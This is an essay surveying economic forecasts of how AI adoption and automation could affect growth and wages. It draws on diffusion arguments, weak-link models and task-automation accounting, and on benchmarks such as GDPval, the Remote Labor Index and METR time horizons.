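*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for slow change. By "normal" they mean that people will absorb AI over decades, as they did electricity and the internet, and stay in control of it. They don't mean that AI is unimportant.

In a 2026 talk, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, early users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and industries restructure. He expects the last stage to take decades and says it has barely begun even in software, where AI has spread fastest. He guesses that in this stage companies might stop buying programs shared by millions of people and have AI write a separate one for each team. Companies that sell the same software to everyone would then need a different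 business.

Programming also shows why the earlier stages don't produce the full gain. Narayanan splits a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. He estimates that writing and debugging made up only about a third of the job. If so, writing and debugging code instantly would make engineers at most 1.5 times as productive until their employers changed how the other two parts are done.

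Narayanan and Kapoor also think slow adoption will slow the development of AI itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a review of their essay, illustrates this with AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars, by contrast, took about twenty years to develop because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads. Where AI must learn from real patients, customers or traffic, developers can't make the next round of improvements until people have used the previous one.

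This argument holds for driving and probably for nursing. It has held up less well for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answer and AI has improved very quickly without depending on changes in the rest of the economy. Narayanan himself now similarly distinguishes tasks whose results are easy to verify from those whose results aren't.

They expect companies to keep people in charge because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes, and they want regulation to reinforce this. Second Thoughts notes that the slow path therefore depends partly on firms choosing to keep human control, which they may not do under competitive pressure. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan advises governments to promote the spread of AI, so he evidently doesn't think its speed is fixed.

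### How many firms and workers use AI

Three surveys from late 2026 give very different impressions because they count different things.

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. The Bureau gives every business equal weight, so a two-person plumbing firm counts as much as a bank. It also counts any use, so a company where one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts as using AI.

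Gallup surveys employees rather than employers. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 percent used it every day. Some of these users probably work for employers that haven't decided to adopt AI.

McKinsey comes closest to measuring economic results. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, about the same as in the previous survey. This figure relies on managers' estimates and counts small and large effects equally. Profit is also an imperfect guide to output, because competition may force companies to pass savings on to customers.

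None of the three shows how much of the nation's work AI does, but an earlier study that Second Thoughts cites does. It found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study also found that AI had spread faster than personal computers, which reached 20 percent of people in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how little most people used AI and how much more a computer cost than a chatbot account.

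AI use in late 2026 is therefore widespread but mostly shallow. We would expect this if firms hadn't yet reorganised around AI, but also if AI couldn't yet do most of the work.

### Does slow adoption mean AI isn't good enough?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in December 2025 that people blame slow diffusion to avoid admitting that the models lack important abilities. He said that if AI worked like a human employee on a server, it would spread extremely fast, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could copy a good AI worker without risking a bad hire.

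The labour market supports him on one point, since American employers take on around five million people a month without redesigning the company for each one. New employees learn how things work, ask when something is unclear and remember the answer. If AI could do this as well as a person, firms could put it into existing jobs. The history of electric motors would then be a poor guide, because motors couldn't learn how to fit into a factory.

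Narayanan partly agrees. He suggests that firms that have had little success with AI may know something about its limits that the AI industry doesn't. His team compared models that three leading companies released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. They use "reliability" to mean whether an AI gives consistent results, copes with small changes, detects its own failures and avoids disasters such as deleting a company's database.

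Two AI systems that are each right 70 percent of the time can save a firm different amounts of work. If one always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, the firm can hand those over and keep the rest. If the other fails at random on three tasks in ten, somebody has to check everything it does. The tests his team examined would give both systems the same score.

Missing abilities and slow reorganisation are therefore hard to separate. Firms do much of their reorganising today to make up for what AI can't do reliably. For example, they add checks and split jobs into pieces that AI can handle. They should need to do less of this as AI becomes more dependable. Patel's argument doesn't apply to permission, though. A perfect AI doctor would still need a licence. Cowen also doubts that institutions will adopt AI quickly, and gives university faculty senates as an example.

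### Can AI manage its own introduction?

Shulman expects the delays to shrink as AI improves, because later systems can help firms adopt them. A firm that adopts AI today needs people to choose the tasks, connect the software, write the instructions and train the staff. If AI did this work, each new generation would spread faster than the one before. Shulman therefore thinks AI's economic effect will grow faster than its abilities.

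Second Thoughts adds that the economy can change even if slow firms don't. New companies can build their work around AI from the start and take customers from the old ones, or ignore inconvenient rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. The adoption of electricity offers some support for this, since a new factory could have the better layout from its first day. But competition works less well where the incumbents are hospitals, schools and government offices, which seldom close because a rival is more efficient.

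So far there is little sign of the speed-up. AI improved a great deal between McKinsey's last two surveys, yet the share of companies reporting an effect on profit stayed flat. This is only weak evidence against Shulman, because that share would not rise if companies' gains grew from small to large, and because he was describing more capable AI than most firms were using.

AI might also change the rules. Yudkowsky offered a science-fiction scenario in which someone uses advanced language models on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few rich countries to accept open borders and more housing, and world GDP doubles in four years. He thought any AI that could quickly transform the economy despite bureaucratic resistance would already be dangerously powerful, so there would be no long boom beforehand. Shulman expected a boom before AI became that powerful, from less general systems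 in the many industries where nobody had forbidden them.

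## How the gain grows as more kinds of task are automated

Shulman's boom depends on AI spreading through many industries before it can do everything. The weak-link formula can show the value of that spread. The table assumes σ is 0.3 and AI does an unlimited amount of the work it takes over, for free. The middle column assumes the people and machines that used to do this work produce nothing elsewhere, while the last column assumes they move to the remaining tasks and are equally useful there.

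| Share of today's costs that AI takes over | Output if nothing else changes | Output if freed people and machines move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.009 times | 1.03 times |
| One third (half of all labour) | 1.19 times | 1.8 times |
| Two thirds | 1.60 times | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

The last tasks to be automated raise output the most. Each time the share of tasks that AI hasn't taken over halves, output in the middle column rises by 35 percent. Going from no automation to 50 percent therefore brings the same proportional gain as going from 98 to 99 percent. This is because nothing is spent on tasks that AI does for free, so once AI does 98 percent of the work, all spending goes to the tasks that make up the other 2 percent of today's costs. Automating half of those tasks is like automating half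 of the economy again.

Jones compares the economy to a chain and says that making 17 of its 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If all the links cost the same, the formula gives 2.25 times the output. That is a modest gain for infinite improvements in 17 links, but an economy growing at 2 percent a year would need 41 years to match it.

The one-third row stands for AI that does all cognitive work. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks. Their March 2026 draft gives the gain as 18 percent, but the formula gives 19, the figure that a post on the blog Conversable Economist quotes from Jones's published article. The post describes the case as AI replacing 50 percent of economic inputs. This must mean half of labour, since replacing half of all inputs would give a gain of 35 percent.

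The 19 percent gain is probably too low as a forecast, even if the value of σ is right, because it assumes that every accountant and programmer stays idle. If they all retrained as builders, nurses and drivers, and the economy had no more machines and buildings than before, the gain would be 48 percent. If investment kept pace, it would be 78 percent. Over 20 years, these three gains would add about 0.9, 2 and 3 percentage points a year to growth. Even the lowest would raise growth in US GDP per person by almost half, though Conversable Economist calls the likely effect modest for a decade or two.

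### How much past growth came from machines taking on new tasks

The table treats automation as a single jump. In practice machines have taken over tasks gradually, and Jones and Tonetti measured what this has contributed to US growth since 1950. They start from an equation:

TFP growth = baseline growth + machines' share of income × (how fast machines improve − how fast people improve)

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and anything unrelated to machines, such as better product design. For private business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are roughly:

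1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The baseline is the hardest part to estimate. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines did about a third of all tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. This let people concentrate on fewer tasks, which by itself should have raised labour productivity by about 2.4 percent a year. Productivity actually rose by 2.3 percent a year, so none of the rise is attributed to people getting better at their tasks. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because they doubt that a college graduate without a computer is much better at writing essays today than one was in 1950.

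The calculation also assumes that the tasks machines took over needed at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that stayed with people. The argument for this is Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, tends to be easier for machines than work people find easy, such as walking.

This accounting leads to the estimate that, with σ at 0.3, at least 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had never taken on new tasks. Machines would have become so cheap at their old tasks that their share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. With almost no spending going to machines, the gap of 3.6 points a year between machines and people would have added little to economic growth.

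Freezing automation from 1987 would have reduced productivity growth in individual industries by between 20 percent (computer manufacturing) and 57 percent (motor vehicles). These losses are smaller mainly because the freeze is shorter. If the accounting is right, past growth came mostly from machines doing more kinds of work, and improving machines without expanding what they did would have added little.

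### Asking a chatbot what machines did in 1957

The weakness is that the share of tasks machines did in each decade comes from ChatGPT, since no statistical office has ever recorded it. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list around a hundred essential tasks in each industry and estimate what percentage of each task machines did in years such as 1957 and 1967, then averaged the answers. They had considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but decided it would be too much work.

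In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their own results. The March draft tests this by assuming that automation happened only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. The gap between machines and people then falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and baseline growth rises from −0.1 to 1.1 percent. Nearly all productivity growth would then have come from sources other than automation. The draft gives no frozen-automation result for this case, but by the same formula, the loss that the method can establish drops from 87 percent to at most 3 percent.

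An error that large is quite possible. ChatGPT's estimate of the share of a car factory's management done by machines in 1957 can't be much better than an informed guess. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times, which will test the answers' consistency but not their accuracy. They also told ChatGPT to list only tasks that existed both in 1950 and today. People do much of the work that has appeared since 1950, such as repairing computers, so omitting this work may make automation look faster than it was.

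The simulations of the future depend on ChatGPT, but the table of gains at the start doesn't, because it requires only σ and today's cost shares.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti turn their accounting into a forecast by adding a feedback loop. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and a fixed share of that output pays for research that produces more ideas. They run two simulations, both starting in 2020. In the slower one, machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the faster one, the gap is 9.5 points, as it has been in computer manufacturing.

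If past trends continue, the loop speeds up growth very slowly. In the most recent results, which Jones presented in May 2026, income per person in 2060 is 15 percent above its old trend. The estimate was 19 percent in the January draft and 13 percent in the March draft, but the conclusion is the same.

The faster simulation has changed more. In the March draft, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. In the May results, it reaches 13 percent, and income is 3.2 times its old trend in 2040 and 23.5 times in 2050. Bayesian Investor quotes the same 13 percent in July and gives σ as 0.2, so Jones and Tonetti may now be assuming that weak links hold back output even more. With σ at 0.2, free cognitive work would add 11 percent to output instead of 19 percent.

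The dates in the faster simulation are misleading, because simulated growth is already 4.7 percent in 2020, more than twice the real trend. It makes more sense to count the years from when machines in general begin to improve as computers have. If that happened today, growth would reach 13 percent in about 2046.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the whole loop, which Jones and Tonetti write as Φ. If Φ is above 1, each round of the loop produces a larger proportional gain than the last, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate:

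long-run growth per person = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

Φ is about 2 in the faster simulation and 0.95 in the slower one, which is based on past trends. If population grows by 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. That is far faster than any growth in history, but the economy takes centuries to get near it.

That result is fragile, because a small change in Φ matters a great deal when Φ is close to 1. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula that links Φ to the speed of past automation. Halving that speed, with nothing else changed, lowers Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent a year. So if ChatGPT overestimated the speed by a factor of two, the slower simulation may predict no acceleration.

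### Does the list of human tasks have an end?

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three endings: machines take over every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks for good, or the human share shrinks forever without reaching zero. If people keep 3 percent, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, however good the machines become. Their examples of work that people may go on doing for decades include looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

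If past trends continue, the three endings look the same for the first 75 years, because the economy is still far from running out of tasks to automate. If all machines improve like computers, the endings diverge before 2060. Forecasting the next twenty years therefore requires estimating how fast machines will take over tasks, but not whether some work will stay human forever.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh put the same question in terms of computing power in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume technology automates steadily more complex ones. Wages can rise forever if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can get, because people always have something left to do. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it, and Korinek and Suh define AGI as that point. They consider one scenario without AGI, one in which it arrives within about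 twenty years, and one in which it arrives in about five.

Output grows faster in both AGI scenarios, but wages don't keep rising with it. Automation lowers wages by pushing workers into fewer tasks, while investment in machines raises wages by making the remaining workers more valuable. Wages can therefore rise for years under partial automation and then collapse when machines take over the last tasks, or fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Jones expects a similar pattern within single jobs. Automating 75 percent of radiologists' tasks can raise their pay, while self-driving cars lower the pay of Uber drivers.

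Some of the last tasks left to humans may not limit output. Bayesian Investor accepts that people may go on caring for dementia patients and playing professional sport, but argues that industry can expand without either. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires the task to grow without limit too or become infinitely valuable. It calls a task accessory if output can grow without limit while the amount of the task stays fixed and its price stays bounded.

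Restrepo suggests that energy, food, shelter, logistics and science are bottlenecks, and that the arts, fine dining, religious work and perhaps academic economics are accessory. He assumes that AGI can do any work, including physical work, with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the accessory work, but that work doesn't slow growth. Output grows as fast as computing power.

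Restrepo explains why machines and people can't keep doing half of the essential work each, even though specialising might seem more efficient, as it is when two countries trade. The machines' half would keep expanding while the human half stayed the same size, so the economy would soon gain more from putting extra computing power into the human half. People would still have jobs, but their wages would stop growing. A worker would earn no more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of GDP would fall towards zero.

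In Jones and Tonetti's model every task is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, because σ is below 1 for all of them. If Restrepo is right that some tasks aren't bottlenecks, Jones and Tonetti's case with 3 percent of tasks left to people could be far too pessimistic. But the definition is hard to apply, and Restrepo offers his lists only as possible examples. If manufactured goods cost almost nothing, people might bid up the price of a table with a human waiter until restaurants took a large share of spending, even though restaurant meals look accessory.

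The theory also gives little guidance on timing. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The world's computing power therefore equals that of 1,000 to 100,000 brains, compared with a workforce of more than three billion. Computing power grew roughly a thousandfold over the past two decades, and at that pace it would take another 25 to 40 years to match the workforce. AI companies are now adding computing power much faster than that, but AGI could still arrive well before there is enough to do everybody's work.

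### What if only thinking becomes cheap?

Restrepo assumes that machines can do physical work as soon as AGI arrives. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in the Brookings working paper *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, instead divide production into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector, where a person or machine has to be present. They assume that AI can take over the intelligence sector completely, but that robots improve much more slowly.

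Kording and Marinescu count surgery, arguing a case in court and teaching a class as physical because they happen in person, even though they take a lot of thought. Their line between the sectors therefore differs from the usual one between office work and manual work. AI can write better lesson plans, but somebody still has to teach the children, and pupils did worse when schools moved online during the pandemic. A smarter control system can reduce waste in a car factory but can't make the machines run faster than their parts allow.

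The two sectors are complements, so the benefit of extra intelligence shrinks towards zero as AI becomes abundant, which Kording and Marinescu call saturation. The total gain can still be large. At the height of the pandemic, about 60 percent of workers could work remotely. If those workers earn 60 percent of all wages, the intelligence sector's labour costs come to about 40 percent of GDP. Making that work free would raise output by 24 percent with σ at 0.3, by 67 percent at 0.5 and by 230 percent at 0.7. Kording and Marinescu take their value of σ from a study of manufacturing whose estimates run from 0.5 to 0.7, so even their cautious model allows a very large gain.

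Wages depend on how quickly AI capacity grows. In the main simulation, where AI capacity stays fixed, wages rise at first and then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. If capacity doubles every six months, wages keep rising until they level off some time after AI has taken over all the intelligence work.

Some of their evidence for saturation is weak. They point out that people with very high IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that science has produced smaller advances per researcher as the number of researchers has grown. The first finding compares people within a narrow range of intelligence, so it is weak evidence about billions of fast, cheap AI workers. The second supports their argument better, although the cause may only be that each discovery makes the next one harder.

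A more basic problem is that intelligence can improve the physical sector itself. Engineers who design a better robot or a cheaper way to make cement raise physical output without extra workers. Kording and Marinescu say that the limit rises if technology gradually turns physical tasks into virtual ones, or makes the two easier to substitute. The limit they describe therefore holds only while physical technology lags.

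### Tools that assist and agents that replace

AI could also help with every kind of work without taking any of it over. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme cases. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI works unsupervised at least as well as people do, and companies can run as many copies as their computing power allows. Sytsma simulated both cases many times over the period from 2025 to 2045, varying the assumptions about the economy and the technology.

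On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster. Tool World grows only about 0.2 points faster than it would without AI, which is close to Acemoglu's estimate. By 2045, Agent World's GDP is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's.

The average multiple of 3.6 is higher than the typical result because in a few simulations Agent World ends up hundreds or thousands of times richer. A gap of 3.8 points a year compounds to only about 2.1 times over 20 years, and the median gap of 2.6 points compounds to about 1.7 times.

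Two assumptions explain most of the variation between simulations: how many AI agents a given amount of computing power can run, and how much of its income the economy invests in computing. Tool World comes out ahead in about 2 percent of simulations, in which agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

Agent World's advantage reaches 25 points a year or more by 2045 when AI agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, and is much smaller below that share. Sytsma concludes that complete transformation brings a different kind of growth than partial integration does. This resembles the weak-link result, but at 90 percent there are also nine AI researchers for every human one, so much of the jump may come from the number of researchers alone.

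Sytsma acknowledges that the set-up determines the direction of the result. The number of human researchers limits progress in Tool World, and Agent World removes that limit by definition. Agent World also assumes that companies have made the agents safe and can introduce them at no significant cost, so the comparison doesn't show which world is more likely. It mainly shows that AI has to be able to work alone, as well as cover many fields, before growth changes much, because an assistant for every profession would still leave the economy short of people.

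### How fast could the last bottlenecks fall?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history by automating science. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he says the weakest part of that argument is that AI might automate only 99 percent of what scientific progress needs.

If the weak-link formula applies to research, the last row of the first table implies that research output rises 7.2 times when scientists stay at their old tasks, and 720 times when they all move to the remaining 1 percent of tasks, which would then have a hundred times as many people. The larger figure is realistic only where adding people speeds up the work. It wouldn't apply to a five-year drug trial, for example, because a hundred times as many doctors couldn't finish the trial in three weeks.

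The economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, debated this in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), published in the magazine Asterisk. Clancy expected AI to run into many small bottlenecks instead of one large one. Experiments take time, some knowledge exists only in the physical world, and laws and customs keep people in certain jobs. None of these would stop growth from accelerating, but together they could slow it a great deal.

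Besiroglu argues that AI could accelerate growth by restoring an old feedback loop. For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it because an economy that can use computers as workers can spend its extra income on more of them. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible, but that high confidence in it isn't justified.

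The formula helps show where the two disagree. Suppose AI does everything except ten unrelated tasks that each account for 1 percent of today's costs. Output can then reach at most 2.7 times its original level. Automating the first of the ten raises that limit by less than 5 percent, while automating the ninth raises it by 35 percent. If engineers and lawmakers have to deal with the tasks one at a time, as Clancy's examples suggest, most of the gain arrives late. Self-driving cars, which have been in development for two decades, are an example of such slow progress. If a single improvement in AI automates most of the ten together, the gain is sudden.

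Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, find much faster growth than Jones and Tonetti. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI takes over all research on software but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This may still be an application of the rule that the last tasks matter most. Software research is a small field, so AI could plausibly take over every task in it, and then no human weak link would slow that field's progress.

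Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough. That is a big condition, because Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how fast automation will advance. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, growth doesn't explode even when AI does all scientific work, partly because Restrepo assumes that research can't affect how fast computing power grows.

Cunningham argues that if tasks only people can do are still holding back output, then AI can't yet do everything people can, so AGI hasn't arrived. Such tasks can therefore explain slow growth before AGI, but not after it. This is true if AGI includes physical work, as it does for Jones and Restrepo. If it covers only cognitive work, a shortage of builders and nurses could hold output back for years after AGI arrives.

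The formula also fits Yudkowsky's expectation that GDP will stay near its trend until very late, since most of the gain comes from the last few percent of tasks. Jones uses the same arithmetic to predict a gradual acceleration over decades. They disagree about how long AI will take to automate those last few percent.

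## How many kinds of work present AI can do

AlphaFold does one kind of work, predicting the shapes of molecules. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude learned from text on nearly every subject, so a single model can draft a lease, explain a blood test and fix a spreadsheet. But most jobs also require dependable results, projects that run for days or weeks, or physical work. AI is much more uneven in these areas, so how broad it looks depends on what a test measures.

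### Office tasks with a clear brief

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built *GDPval*, the widest test of paid office work. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, chosen for having the highest total pay in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

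GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched or beat the human expert 13.7 percent of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, scored 47.6 percent. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a score of 84.9 percent, which means the graders usually liked the model's work at least as much as the professional's. A second human expert of equal skill would score a little over 50 percent, depending on how often the graders declared a tie.

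Progress continued in the second half of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks to rank models against each other. In November, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, led the ranking and was 136 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, released in July. On the usual scale for such ratings, that means the newer model wins about 69 percent of comparisons between the two. The ranking doesn't include people, so it can't show how the 84.9 percent figure has changed.

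The 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP. If AI did all their work for free, output would rise by 5 percent if the workers stayed idle and 16 percent if they all moved to other tasks, according to the weak-link formula with σ at 0.3. But GDPval leaves out some of what these people do, including manual work, conversations with colleagues and clients, and anything that depends on personal data, a firm's own software or unwritten knowledge. Its briefs also give the AI everything it needs to know, whereas people at work often have to find out what the problem is before they can solve it. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the brief gave them less context.

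AI scores much lower on tests with messier conditions. APEX-Agents sets two-hour tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the best model scored 30 percent on it in February, when the best GDPval score was 74 percent. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests tax work in which the AI must search a client's records and notice problems the client has missed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8 percent of attempts. The figure is low partly because a pass requires 95 percent of the marks, but a single missed item can spoil a tax return.

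### Whole freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete through the website Upwork, including animated advertisements, product models and floor plans. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

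| Best published score | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | 74% | 4.2% |
| April 2026 | 84.9% | – |
| July 2026 | – | 15.8% |

Claude Fable 5 achieved the July score, which was reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent in the same round, but 84.9 percent on GDPval.

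Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. GDPval mostly asks for research and writing, while the freelance projects usually require the AI to operate design software and judge how the result looks or sounds. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model that didn't match it. Scale Labs found that 46 percent of earlier agents' failures involved amateurish quality and 36 percent involved incomplete work.

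Better test conditions explain some of the rise from 2.5 percent. The first agents had an hour and $30 per project. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more software and at least $50. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 in the same round. Fable 5 had a larger budget mainly because it costs more to run, so most of the difference in scores probably comes from the model. Stronger models have appeared since July, so the current score is probably higher.

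The index samples a tiny part of the economy. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes physical labour, direct contact with clients and work whose results take a long time to show. Brand and Burnham add that evaluators must be able to judge the output by looking or listening, which favours multimedia work. They expect that even AI with very high scores on these tests would change jobs more than replace them. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

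### The length of task AI can finish

METR, a research group that evaluates AI, measures breadth differently, by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the AI takes.

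*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing a little over threefold a year. The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculates from METR's early 2026 data that growth had reached about tenfold a year, but forecasts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

A 50 percent chance of success isn't much use to most employers. GPT-5's horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success but 26 minutes at 80 percent, according to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak also expects a "messiness tax" when AI moves from tidy tests to real work. He suspects that the tax lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. If so, AI's performance on real work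 would lag behind its performance on tests by a fixed delay.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, and software makes up only about 2 percent of the economy. The set also has too few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased it to 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

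Applying the trend to other work is risky. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on its freelance projects and found that AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. Models finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which professionals do quickly. The time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI in programming, but across many kinds of work, the type of task matters more.

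### Small errors in long jobs

Even an AI that can do every step of a job may fail at the whole job. Suppose it gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. It then completes a 50-step job with probability 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. To succeed nine times in ten, it would need to average fewer than one mistake in 470 steps.

Checking can help a great deal. In the table, each step is checked, and the AI retries it once if the check finds a mistake.

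| Success per step | 50 steps, no checks | Checks catch half of mistakes | Checks catch every mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 26% | 88% |
| 98% | 36% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | Almost 100% |

An AI that is right 98 percent of the time becomes dependable if checks catch all of its mistakes, but if they catch only half, it still fails at two jobs in five. The AI could instead repeat the whole job until it passes a final check, and five attempts would give it a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

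These figures are correct only if each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. That is often true after a slip in arithmetic, but an AI that has misunderstood the client may make the same mistake every time. Retrying also can't undo some mistakes, such as sending a payment to the wrong account or deleting the only copy of a file. It therefore works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can test the answer and a failed attempt does little harm.

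For other kinds of work, checking the result can be as hard as doing the job. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators. It approved 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3 percent, so at least three in five of its approvals were wrong. The judge had the same trouble operating design software as the AI it was judging, so it would have missed problems like the malformed bathroom. It did rank the models in nearly the right order, and a separate AI critic improved the results by sending work back for revision. An imperfect check can therefore improve AI's work, but a person still needs to review the work before accepting it.

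People can check the work instead, but GDPval's graders needed over an hour for each comparison, on tasks that take about seven hours to do, and two experts agreed only 71 percent of the time. If AI does such a task for almost nothing and a person spends an hour checking it, the firm still saves most of the labour, as long as the work usually passes.

METR's results suggest that the 50-step calculation is too simple in one way. If an AI made mistakes at a constant rate, the tasks it could finish 80 percent of the time would be about a third as long as the ones it could finish half the time. For GPT-5 they were about a fifth as long. So its failures depend on more than the number of steps, and it fails at some short tasks while completing some long ones. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Newer models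 already do some of the checking and retrying on their own.

### The work people bring to AI

Capability tests don't measure whether anyone wants AI for a given job. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series published by Anthropic, reports what people use Claude for. Massenkoff and McCrory's study has the most useful figures on breadth and is the source of the 14 percent in Anthropic's scenarios. Nearly all of that 14 percent is cognitive work, since the average score was 22 percent in cognitive occupations and only 1 percent in the rest.

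This measure covers the whole economy, unlike GDPval or the freelance projects, but only one company's AI. It also misses tasks that AI could do but people haven't tried using it for, and counts tasks where people use AI and then redo much of the work, so it is better evidence of where AI is useful than of what AI could take over.

The range of uses is growing. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of freelance work and combining tasks in new ways. Projects that involved AI had larger budgets and needed more hours. Both companies stand to gain from these findings, and clients who ask for AI skills are still hiring a person.

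The 1 percent figure reflects the largest gap in AI's abilities, which is physical work. Language models can tell a plumber how to fix a boiler but can't fix it themselves. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) published an early version of a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot through ten household and industrial tasks. A similar test with real robot arms had come out a month earlier. Testers have measured AI's ability to do office work since 2025 but are only starting to measure its ability to do physical work.

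### Will breadth arrive gradually or all at once?

If AI masters one kind of work after another, each will add to output before the next arrives, but if a single advance lets AI do most kinds of work, there may be no economic boom beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated which was more likely in 2021, and much of their argument was about whether the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans suggests that AI will improve suddenly.

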